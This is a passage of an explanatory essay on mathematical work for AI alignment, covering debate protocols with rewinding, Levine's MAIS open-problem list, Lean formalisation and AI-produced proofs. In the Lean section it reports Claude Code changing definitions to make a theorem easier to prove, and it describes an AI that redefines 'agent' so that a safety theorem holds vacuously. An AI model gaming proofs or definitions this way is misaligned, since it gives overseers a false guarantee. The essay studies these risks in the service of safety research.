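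Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, physicists at Stanford, brought to the project an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein had developed with G. Bruno De Luca. An optimiser trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Many settings of the weights give few errors, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Energy Conserving Descent treats training somewhat like the motion of a ball that rolls without friction. The ball never settles, but physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each region.

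The project will test the method on larger networks and test whether developers can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions. This bears on the sketch's first claim, about where training ends up, but the physicists did not start from a gap in the sketch. The easiest part to test is whether the method trains networks faster or better. Faster or better training would help anyone who builds AI, but the method would improve safety only if aligned and misaligned solutions differ in some way that the optimiser can control. The institute's description suggests that aligned solutions are more complex, which nobody has established for advanced systems.

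Some grants pay for the preparatory work that Simon described. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Benjamin Van Roy to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. If the project succeeds, other mathematicians may be able to prove theorems about the model.

### A first result

Guan and colleagues, who are experts in proof systems, acknowledge support from the Alignment Project in their October 2026 paper on rewinding. They remove an assumption that had always been part of debate, that at least one of the two AI systems will argue for the truth. An overseer who distrusts every available system can't rely on that assumption.

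Their method relies on developers being able to save an AI system's state and return to it. The overseer asks a question, rewinds the system, and asks another. The system doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination relied on the same idea. The idea is also a simple case of what Bergemann and Morris call memory design.

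The method applies to calculations that draw on many human judgements but don't depend on any small share of them. Suppose the result stays the same unless more than 10 per cent of the judgements change. If a system reports a false result and its calculation is otherwise correct, more than 10 per cent of the judgements it relied on must be false. An overseer who checks 44 of them at random has a less than 1 per cent chance of missing every false one (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097). The overseer must still confirm the rest of the calculation without repeating it, and rewinding reduces the work this takes.

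In a small experiment, an image classifier that saw only six pixels replaced the human judge. The overseer consulted it about 76 times to check calculations that used it up to 67 million times. But somebody has to write down the whole calculation beforehand, and the system must be unable to store information that survives the rewinding. Guan and colleagues mention a system that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. To apply the method, developers would first have to turn that task into a fixed calculation that specifies where each human judgement is used.

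The condition is closely related to stability. Li and colleagues observe that a stable calculation always has low fractional block sensitivity. So two groups using different methods have found that people can check an AI system's work with little effort when the result doesn't depend on a few judgements. This makes it more likely that the condition reflects something about oversight in general and isn't just a convenience for one proof.

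### What it costs to redirect a scientist

Governments have often used money to try to move scientists to new subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. He found that it took a lot of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. He also found that the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

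The finding is about medical researchers and may not hold for economists or complexity theorists, and some people may need less money to move into alignment. But it helps explain why the Alignment Project let applicants bring their own questions. Bergemann and Morris could keep their theory and Silverstein could keep her optimiser, so neither project required an expensive change of direction. However, this approach gives the institute less control over which gaps in the safety case get attention. If everyone chooses the gap nearest their existing work, nobody may work on some of the others.

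The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports the Alignment Project but also runs Safeguarded AI, a programme that pays mathematicians and computer scientists to work on a single agenda. The original plan was to build a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI system would affect, state precisely which outcomes are acceptable, and have AI produce proofs that the system's actions will stay within those limits. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that include experts in formal verification and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that the student in the first section had failed to connect with alignment.

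A category theorist who joins such a programme doesn't have to work out how the mathematics might help, because the agenda already specifies its role. The parts are also more likely to fit together when one programme directs them. But they all depend on somebody being able to state what is safe precisely enough to prove something about it, which is the assumption Aaronson questioned in his objection to formal verification. The institute's grants would suffer less if any one idea failed, although its theoretical problems rely heavily on debate.

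The institute has not yet held a second call in which it could improve its lists. In February 2026 it said applications would open that summer, and the Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* still gave the same date in March. By August the Alignment Project said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Irving had left for Resolution by then.

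## Levine's problem list for mathematicians and AI systems that solve such problems

The Alignment Project paid experts to turn from their own subjects to alignment. By the summer of 2026, many mathematicians were already looking for something else to do because AI systems had begun to prove the theorems they worked on. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by a mathematician, describes amateurs who ask a model for a career-making proof and get one, and senior researchers who leave for AI companies. A year earlier, the mathematician's colleagues had responded to the argument that AI might kill everyone with incredulous stares, but now they also asked, "So what should I do now?" The mathematician had no good answer, and getting colleagues to work on alignment was only a "stretch goal" of the post.

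One participant in the discussion asked whether neat mathematical problems had ever produced obviously useful work, or brought anyone into alignment who would have ignored the general arguments. In the same discussion, Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, announced a new attempt, consisting of the survey *Math for AI Safety*, dated September 2026, and a public repository of open problems called MAIS.

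### Eight problems and how AI helped to write them

Levine arranged the survey by mathematical field so that readers can turn straight to their own. Each part explains why the field matters for safety, presents at least one theorem, and ends with open problems for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. The survey has eight problems, most of which come with a small case to start with. The table shows five of the eight problems.

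| Problem | Field | What to find out | First case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS-01 | Logic | How long a proof search two FairBots need before they cooperate | Run the search for two specific programs |
| MAIS-02 | Probability | How many tests reveal an agent's model of the world | Worlds with two variables |
| MAIS-04 | Algebra | How much accuracy a network loses if it keeps its concepts apart | One penalty added during training |
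| MAIS-06 | Geometry | Whether the simplest networks for an addition task are also readable | Addition modulo 5 with nine neurons |
| MAIS-08 | Analysis | Which goal a network learns when two goals fit its training | A network only two neurons wide |

MAIS-08 has the most obvious link to safety. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right, and it ran past the coin when they moved it. Levine reduces the game to a single line and supposes that the developers move the coin in a small share of training episodes. The task is to calculate how likely the network is to learn "move right" anyway. For the simplest, linear policies, the answer depends on how the developers encode the game and not on the network's random starting weights. The question is still open for networks of finite width.

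AI systems did much of the work on the list. Claude Opus 4 read about 100 papers on AI safety and drafted the survey in Levine's style, and Levine edited the drafts extensively. One night in July, while Levine slept, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then asked a model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was open, well-posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed went into the repository.

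Those checks and the arrangement by field cover most of the four conditions. The link to safety is the weak point, because a problem only has to be "plausibly relevant", which is a lower standard than an explicit argument with its assumptions stated. Two of the problems show how much difference this makes.

### Reading a world-model from choices

MAIS-02 builds on a theorem that Richens and Everitt (2024), of Google DeepMind, proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They asked whether a system that copes well with changed circumstances must learn what causes what. Levine illustrates the question with a thermostat. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. A system that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to keep track of what each device does.

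Suppose an AI system chooses between two drugs for an infection. Drug A eases the symptoms and always scores 0.6. Drug B scores 1 if the infection is susceptible to it and 0 if it is resistant. The system believes that 80 per cent of strain 1 infections and 20 per cent of strain 2 infections are susceptible, but it can't see the strain or susceptibility of a particular infection. Testers who know the scoring rule want to discover these two beliefs by watching which drug the system chooses.

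They first tell the system that every patient has strain 1, and that an earlier treatment has made a fraction β of the infections resistant. Drug B's expected score is now 0.8(1 − β), which is better than 0.6 as long as β is below 0.25. The testers raise β gradually and see the system switch to drug A at 0.25. If *p* is the share of strain 1 infections that the system thinks are susceptible, it must be indifferent at that point:

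> *p*(1 − 0.25) = 0.6, so *p* = 0.8.

Next they say that every patient has strain 2, and that a treatment has made a fraction γ of the infections susceptible. If *q* is the corresponding share for strain 2, drug B's expected score is *q*(1 − γ) + γ. The system switches from A to B at γ = 0.5, so

> 0.5*q* + 0.5 = 0.6, and *q* = 0.2.

The testers have now recovered both numbers. Because *p* and *q* differ, they also know that the system acts as if the strain affects susceptibility, which is a belief about causes.

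Richens and Everitt proved that a method of this kind works for almost all decision problems that meet two requirements. The agent's decision must not alter the facts that determine its score, and the best decision must depend on what the world is like. If the agent is told which change is in force, and makes the best choice after every change of this kind and every random mixture of such changes, then its choices are enough to identify all the causes that influence its score and the probabilities that connect them. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the scores but not their average.

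Because no real agent always makes the best choice, the theorem allows each choice to fall short of the best expected score by up to δ, which is called the agent's regret. If δ is 0.03 in the drug example, the system may switch at any β between about 0.21 and 0.29, and the testers will estimate *p* to be between 0.76 and 0.84. Halving δ roughly halves this error. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

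### The finite-sample question

The proof assumes that the testers can learn exactly how likely the agent is to choose each option under any change they like. A real test shows only one choice. Near the switching point, the agent loses almost nothing by choosing at random, so the testers need about 400 repetitions of each test to estimate how often it chooses drug B to within five percentage points. They must do this for many values of β, and a world with ten yes-or-no variables can be fixed in 1,024 ways. MAIS-02 is the problem of finding how many tests are enough to recover the causes and probabilities to a given accuracy, and how this number depends on the agent's regret.

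A statistician could start on this immediately, and success is clearly defined. A proof that some number of tests suffices is an answer, a proof for a smaller number is a better one, and a proof that no smaller number suffices would settle the problem.

This matters for safety because a system with a good goal can still do harm if its beliefs are wrong. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address. Richens and Everitt add that researchers have defined harm, deception and manipulation in terms of causal models. Applying those definitions to an AI system requires a causal model, which this method could supply.

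Levine points out that the theorem is limited to what an agent's behaviour implies. It does not cover how the agent represents its model internally, or whether it does so at all. A huge table that listed the right drug for every possible test would give the same results as a system that reasoned about strains. Shai and colleagues, by contrast, used regression to look for beliefs in a network's internal numbers. A developer who wanted to find or change the belief inside the system would need a method more like theirs.

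For alignment, it matters even more that the testers have to know the agent's goal. Suppose the system values drug A at 0.4, although the official score is 0.6. If it switches at β = 0.25, the correct value of *p* is 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53, but the testers will still calculate 0.8. Levine notes that without further assumptions nobody can recover both a goal and a world-model from behaviour, because many combinations of the two fit the same choices. Alignment researchers worry most about systems whose goals they don't know. A solution to MAIS-02 would therefore help mainly with checking whether systems that already pursue the intended goal understand their surroundings.

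The requirement that decisions don't affect the world also excludes most of what AI agents do. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems can be extended, and their later paper with David Abel deals with goals that take several steps. In that paper, the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for goals made up of *n* smaller goals in sequence, so an agent that can handle sequences four times as long reveals its model about twice as accurately.

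### Keeping concepts apart in a toy network

MAIS-04 is about interpretability. A network seems to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents each concept as a direction, and these directions overlap. Levine draws five concepts as five arrows in a plane, each 72 degrees from its neighbours. When two neighbouring concepts are active, the network adds their arrows. Measuring the first concept's activity then gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. This interference is tolerable if few concepts are active at once, but it makes it hard for researchers to work out the arrows from the sums alone.

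Researchers usually try to separate the concepts after training. Levine asks whether developers could instead train networks whose concepts are easier to separate. The problem uses a toy network that squeezes a list of numbers, one for each concept, into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore the list, replacing any negative numbers in its output with zero. The *coherence* of the arrows that represent the concepts is the largest absolute value of the cosine of the angle between any two of them. The task is to find the smallest error the network can achieve for each limit on coherence.

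As a first case, Levine suggests proving or refuting that a training penalty on the average squared overlap lowers the largest overlap. An even simpler version, which takes only a few minutes, has four concepts represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, with exactly one concept active at a time.

| Arrangement | Average squared overlap | Largest overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of opposite arrows, at right angles | 1/3 | 1 | None |
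| Arrows at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees | 1/3 | 0.71 | Some |

Opposite arrows cause no error because a concept reads as −1 when its opposite is active, and the network turns that into zero. No arrangement of four arrows in a plane has an average squared overlap below 1/3, so opposite arrows minimize both the error and the penalty. The network will learn them with or without the penalty, which therefore has no effect in this version and leaves the largest overlap at 1.

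Levine's own version is harder because the arrows can have different lengths and several concepts can be active at once, in which case two opposite arrows cancel and the network loses both. But even in the simple version, opposite arrows have the worst possible coherence, although they are easy to tell apart when only one concept is active. A theorem about coherence might therefore not show how easy a network is to interpret.

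This problem meets the first three conditions. Its link to safety depends on what people can learn about real networks from a toy one. Researchers know the toy network's concepts because they chose them, and the concepts occur independently of one another. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model, and many of them tend to occur together. Levine says this violates the assumptions of the classical theorems about recovering directions from data. The idea that language models store concepts as directions is also still a hypothesis.

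A proof about the toy network would thus suggest an experiment, though it would not establish what the same penalty does to a language model. If the penalty can greatly reduce the toy network's overlaps with little loss of accuracy, someone can train a small language model with it and see whether interpretability tools recover more of the model's concepts. If the penalty fails even in the toy network, developers have less reason to try it. Without the language model experiment, mathematicians could keep improving the theorem for years without learning whether it helps, much as researchers did when they studied small changes to photographs. Even if the penalty worked, companies would have to accept a less accurate model to get a more readable one.

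### Computer-checked answers

The AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains, collects results relevant to AI safety with proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It includes verdicts on submitted solutions to Levine's problems. Levine's survey describes no solution to any of the eight problems, but work on the first has corrected a published theorem.

In July 2026, while checking the problem that became MAIS-01, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Andrew Critch's proof that two FairBots with a limited search will cooperate. Critch's paper had been public for ten years. The model proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions. Researchers have since proved a version in Lean, though for a specially designed proof system. The task in MAIS-01 is to find a definite limit on the search length in a standard proof system.

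*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends this work to a collection of programs that read each other's code, and gives a checked theorem for each pair whose outcome is settled. It traces the unsettled pairs to one question in logic, which is whether a system can show, with a proof of limited length, that some false sentence has no proof within that same limit. The obvious method is to go through every possible proof up to the limit, but that takes far too long. A logician who has never thought about AI could work on this question, and the answer would settle several games.

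Lean checks that a proof follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether the definitions mean what people think they mean. An AI system that has to prove every agent of a certain type is safe could change the definition of "agent" so that nothing qualifies, which would make the theorem true but useless. A mathematician seeking funding on Manifund for *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The mathematician proposed to write the definitions and statements by hand and leave most of the proofs to AI. The project needed at least $7,000 and had received no bids.

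### When AI can prove almost anything

When Levine's survey appeared, AI systems were solving much harder problems than those on the list. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

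MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Alpöge started the search in a simpler setting and steered it towards another in which two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No readable version of the proof exists. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

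AI became good at mathematics partly because computers can check the answers, according to alkjash, a mathematician who has written an introduction to AI safety for colleagues. Developers can then train models on mathematics without paying people to mark every attempt. An agreed test of success therefore helps AI systems as much as it helps outside experts. A model may solve MAIS-02 while a mathematician is spending a year on it.

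If an AI system solved one of Levine's problems, that would be good news for someone who cares about safety, since it doesn't matter who finds the proof. Pure mathematics is different, because many people there object to losing the problems. In September, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026) presents it as a sign of growing alarm in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, and that students learn to do research by working on problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some proofs by people are already too long for any one mathematician to absorb, and it may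 take a whole community to interpret what an AI system produces.

An unreadable proof is enough for some alignment problems. For example, a company that wants to know how many tests will reveal a system's world-model needs the number, the assumptions behind it, and a guarantee that the proof is sound. But the assumptions will usually be only approximately true of the company's system. Engineers then need to know which parts of the proof still hold, and they can't learn this from millions of lines of code that nobody understands. Someone would have to explain the proof or prove a new theorem for that system.

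### Definitions and the supply of questions

If proofs are becoming easier to produce, the main constraint is deciding what to prove. The mathematician on Manifund says that theoretical AI safety in particular lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks people or machines to prove theorems, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system.

Terence Tao made a related point at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He said that AI succeeds in mathematics largely because mathematicians have spent centuries building standard definitions, mature theories and textbooks, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely in 1859, and generations of mathematicians then developed the subject around it. Alignment is about two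 decades old and has no textbook of agreed definitions, so AI's successes in mathematics are little evidence of how well it would do at the earlier stage of building definitions and theories.

Even ready-made lists of problems take more preparation than they seem to. The mathematician Paul Erdős left around a thousand problems, and AI systems have since solved some of them. But he stated some ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each of those before anyone could settle it. Bloom could rely on the rest of mathematics to decide what was sensible. Anyone doing the same for "make the system honest" would have to choose between versions that alignment researchers disagree about.

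Tao has also warned that good questions may run out, because people are mining open problems in a "non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge effort to solve it with AI before the original project has had time to develop. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science.

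The warning applies to alignment, but less directly. Solving an alignment problem is a gain if the solution reduces risk, but there is a loss if further work on the problem would have led to other discoveries. When Garrabrant and colleagues tried to give probabilities to unproved statements, much of the value was in finding out what a good answer would look like. A machine that quickly proved a theorem about the first proposed definition might have ended that search too early. Secrecy would also be especially harmful to alignment because the field needs outsiders, who depend on lists like Levine's to learn what the questions are.

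### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution, which launched as Sequent, is spending heavily on the idea that AI can do much of this research. It brings together Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Geoffrey Irving leads it, and Daniel Murfet is among the founders. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving is providing $160 million, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The grant is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project and was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

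Resolution's founders argue that theory makes alignment research easier to automate. An AI system that runs thousands of experiments will produce more results that look like progress than people can examine. A proof, or even a rough argument of the right form, gives them a second way to reject the false ones. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes to a training method, 20 of which really help, and one in ten useless changes passes the experimental test. About 98 useless changes will pass along with the 20 good ones. If a theoretical check has the same error rate, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about 10 useless changes will remain. The benefit shrinks if both checks tend to make the same errors.

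The theory must also describe real systems well enough to reject the right things. Resolution's founders want guarantees that hold under certain assumptions about training, not a proof that neural networks are safe. They also want experiments that bring actual training closer to those assumptions. They admit that their theories will be toy versions of reality, so even a formal proof will leave some doubt, which another experiment could reduce.

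The founders do not expect alignment to be solved by the method that worked on Erdős's problems, in which an AI system works alone through a large set of well-defined questions. They expect people and AI systems to gradually build up a large body of work together. They also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Mistakes of judgement are hard to catch, and the founders are not confident that automation will succeed in time, even if the AI systems they use are not scheming against them.

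### Work for people, and problems posed by AI

alkjash is more optimistic about what this leaves for mathematicians. People can now contribute mainly "research taste", meaning the ability to pick the right questions and the most elegant way to formalise them, and alkjash thinks nobody has better taste than mathematicians. That is probably true of mathematics. But a mathematician learns to prefer questions that are deep, beautiful or connected to other theorems, and none of these qualities makes a question matter for safety. In the drug example, it takes mathematical skill to see that the testers must know the agent's goal. Seeing that this excludes the most dangerous systems takes some knowledge of alignment.

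Outside experts are therefore left mostly with the work that lists of well-posed problems were meant to spare them. They can propose definitions and argue that these capture what people care about. They can also write formal statements for AI systems to prove, or check that a theorem's assumptions hold for a real system. Economists and psychologists may keep more of their usual work, since no proof can establish how people will respond to an argument or an incentive. alkjash also suggests that mathematicians, who helped create several of the benchmarks AI companies use to measure progress in mathematics, could create benchmarks for alignment.

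There are fewer places to learn this kind of judgement than one might expect given the new funding. Resolution is hiring theorists, but it does not plan to take on people so early in their research careers that they need a lot of mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for beginners elsewhere. An established mathematician may be experienced in research but new to alignment, and so could count as either.

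AI may also take over posing problems. Claude Fable 5 wrote more problems in a night than MIRI's staff published in years, and another model found a mistake in a theorem that specialists had relied on for a decade. Resolution's founders argue that anyone who expects AI to match people at everything must also expect it to acquire research judgement eventually. Levine's method would allow a future model to choose the definitions, state the problems and prove the theorems without help.

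So far the evidence supports a narrower ability. The models had about 100 papers to draw on, and the problems in the survey mostly sharpen questions that people had already asked. MAIS-02 makes a theorem by Richens and Everitt more practical, and MAIS-04 uses a network that researchers at Anthropic had designed. Nobody has yet proposed a new definition of honesty and persuaded alignment researchers with different agendas to adopt it. If an AI system proposed one, people would have more reason to examine it closely than they would a proof, because a system with goals of its own could choose a definition that it already satisfied.
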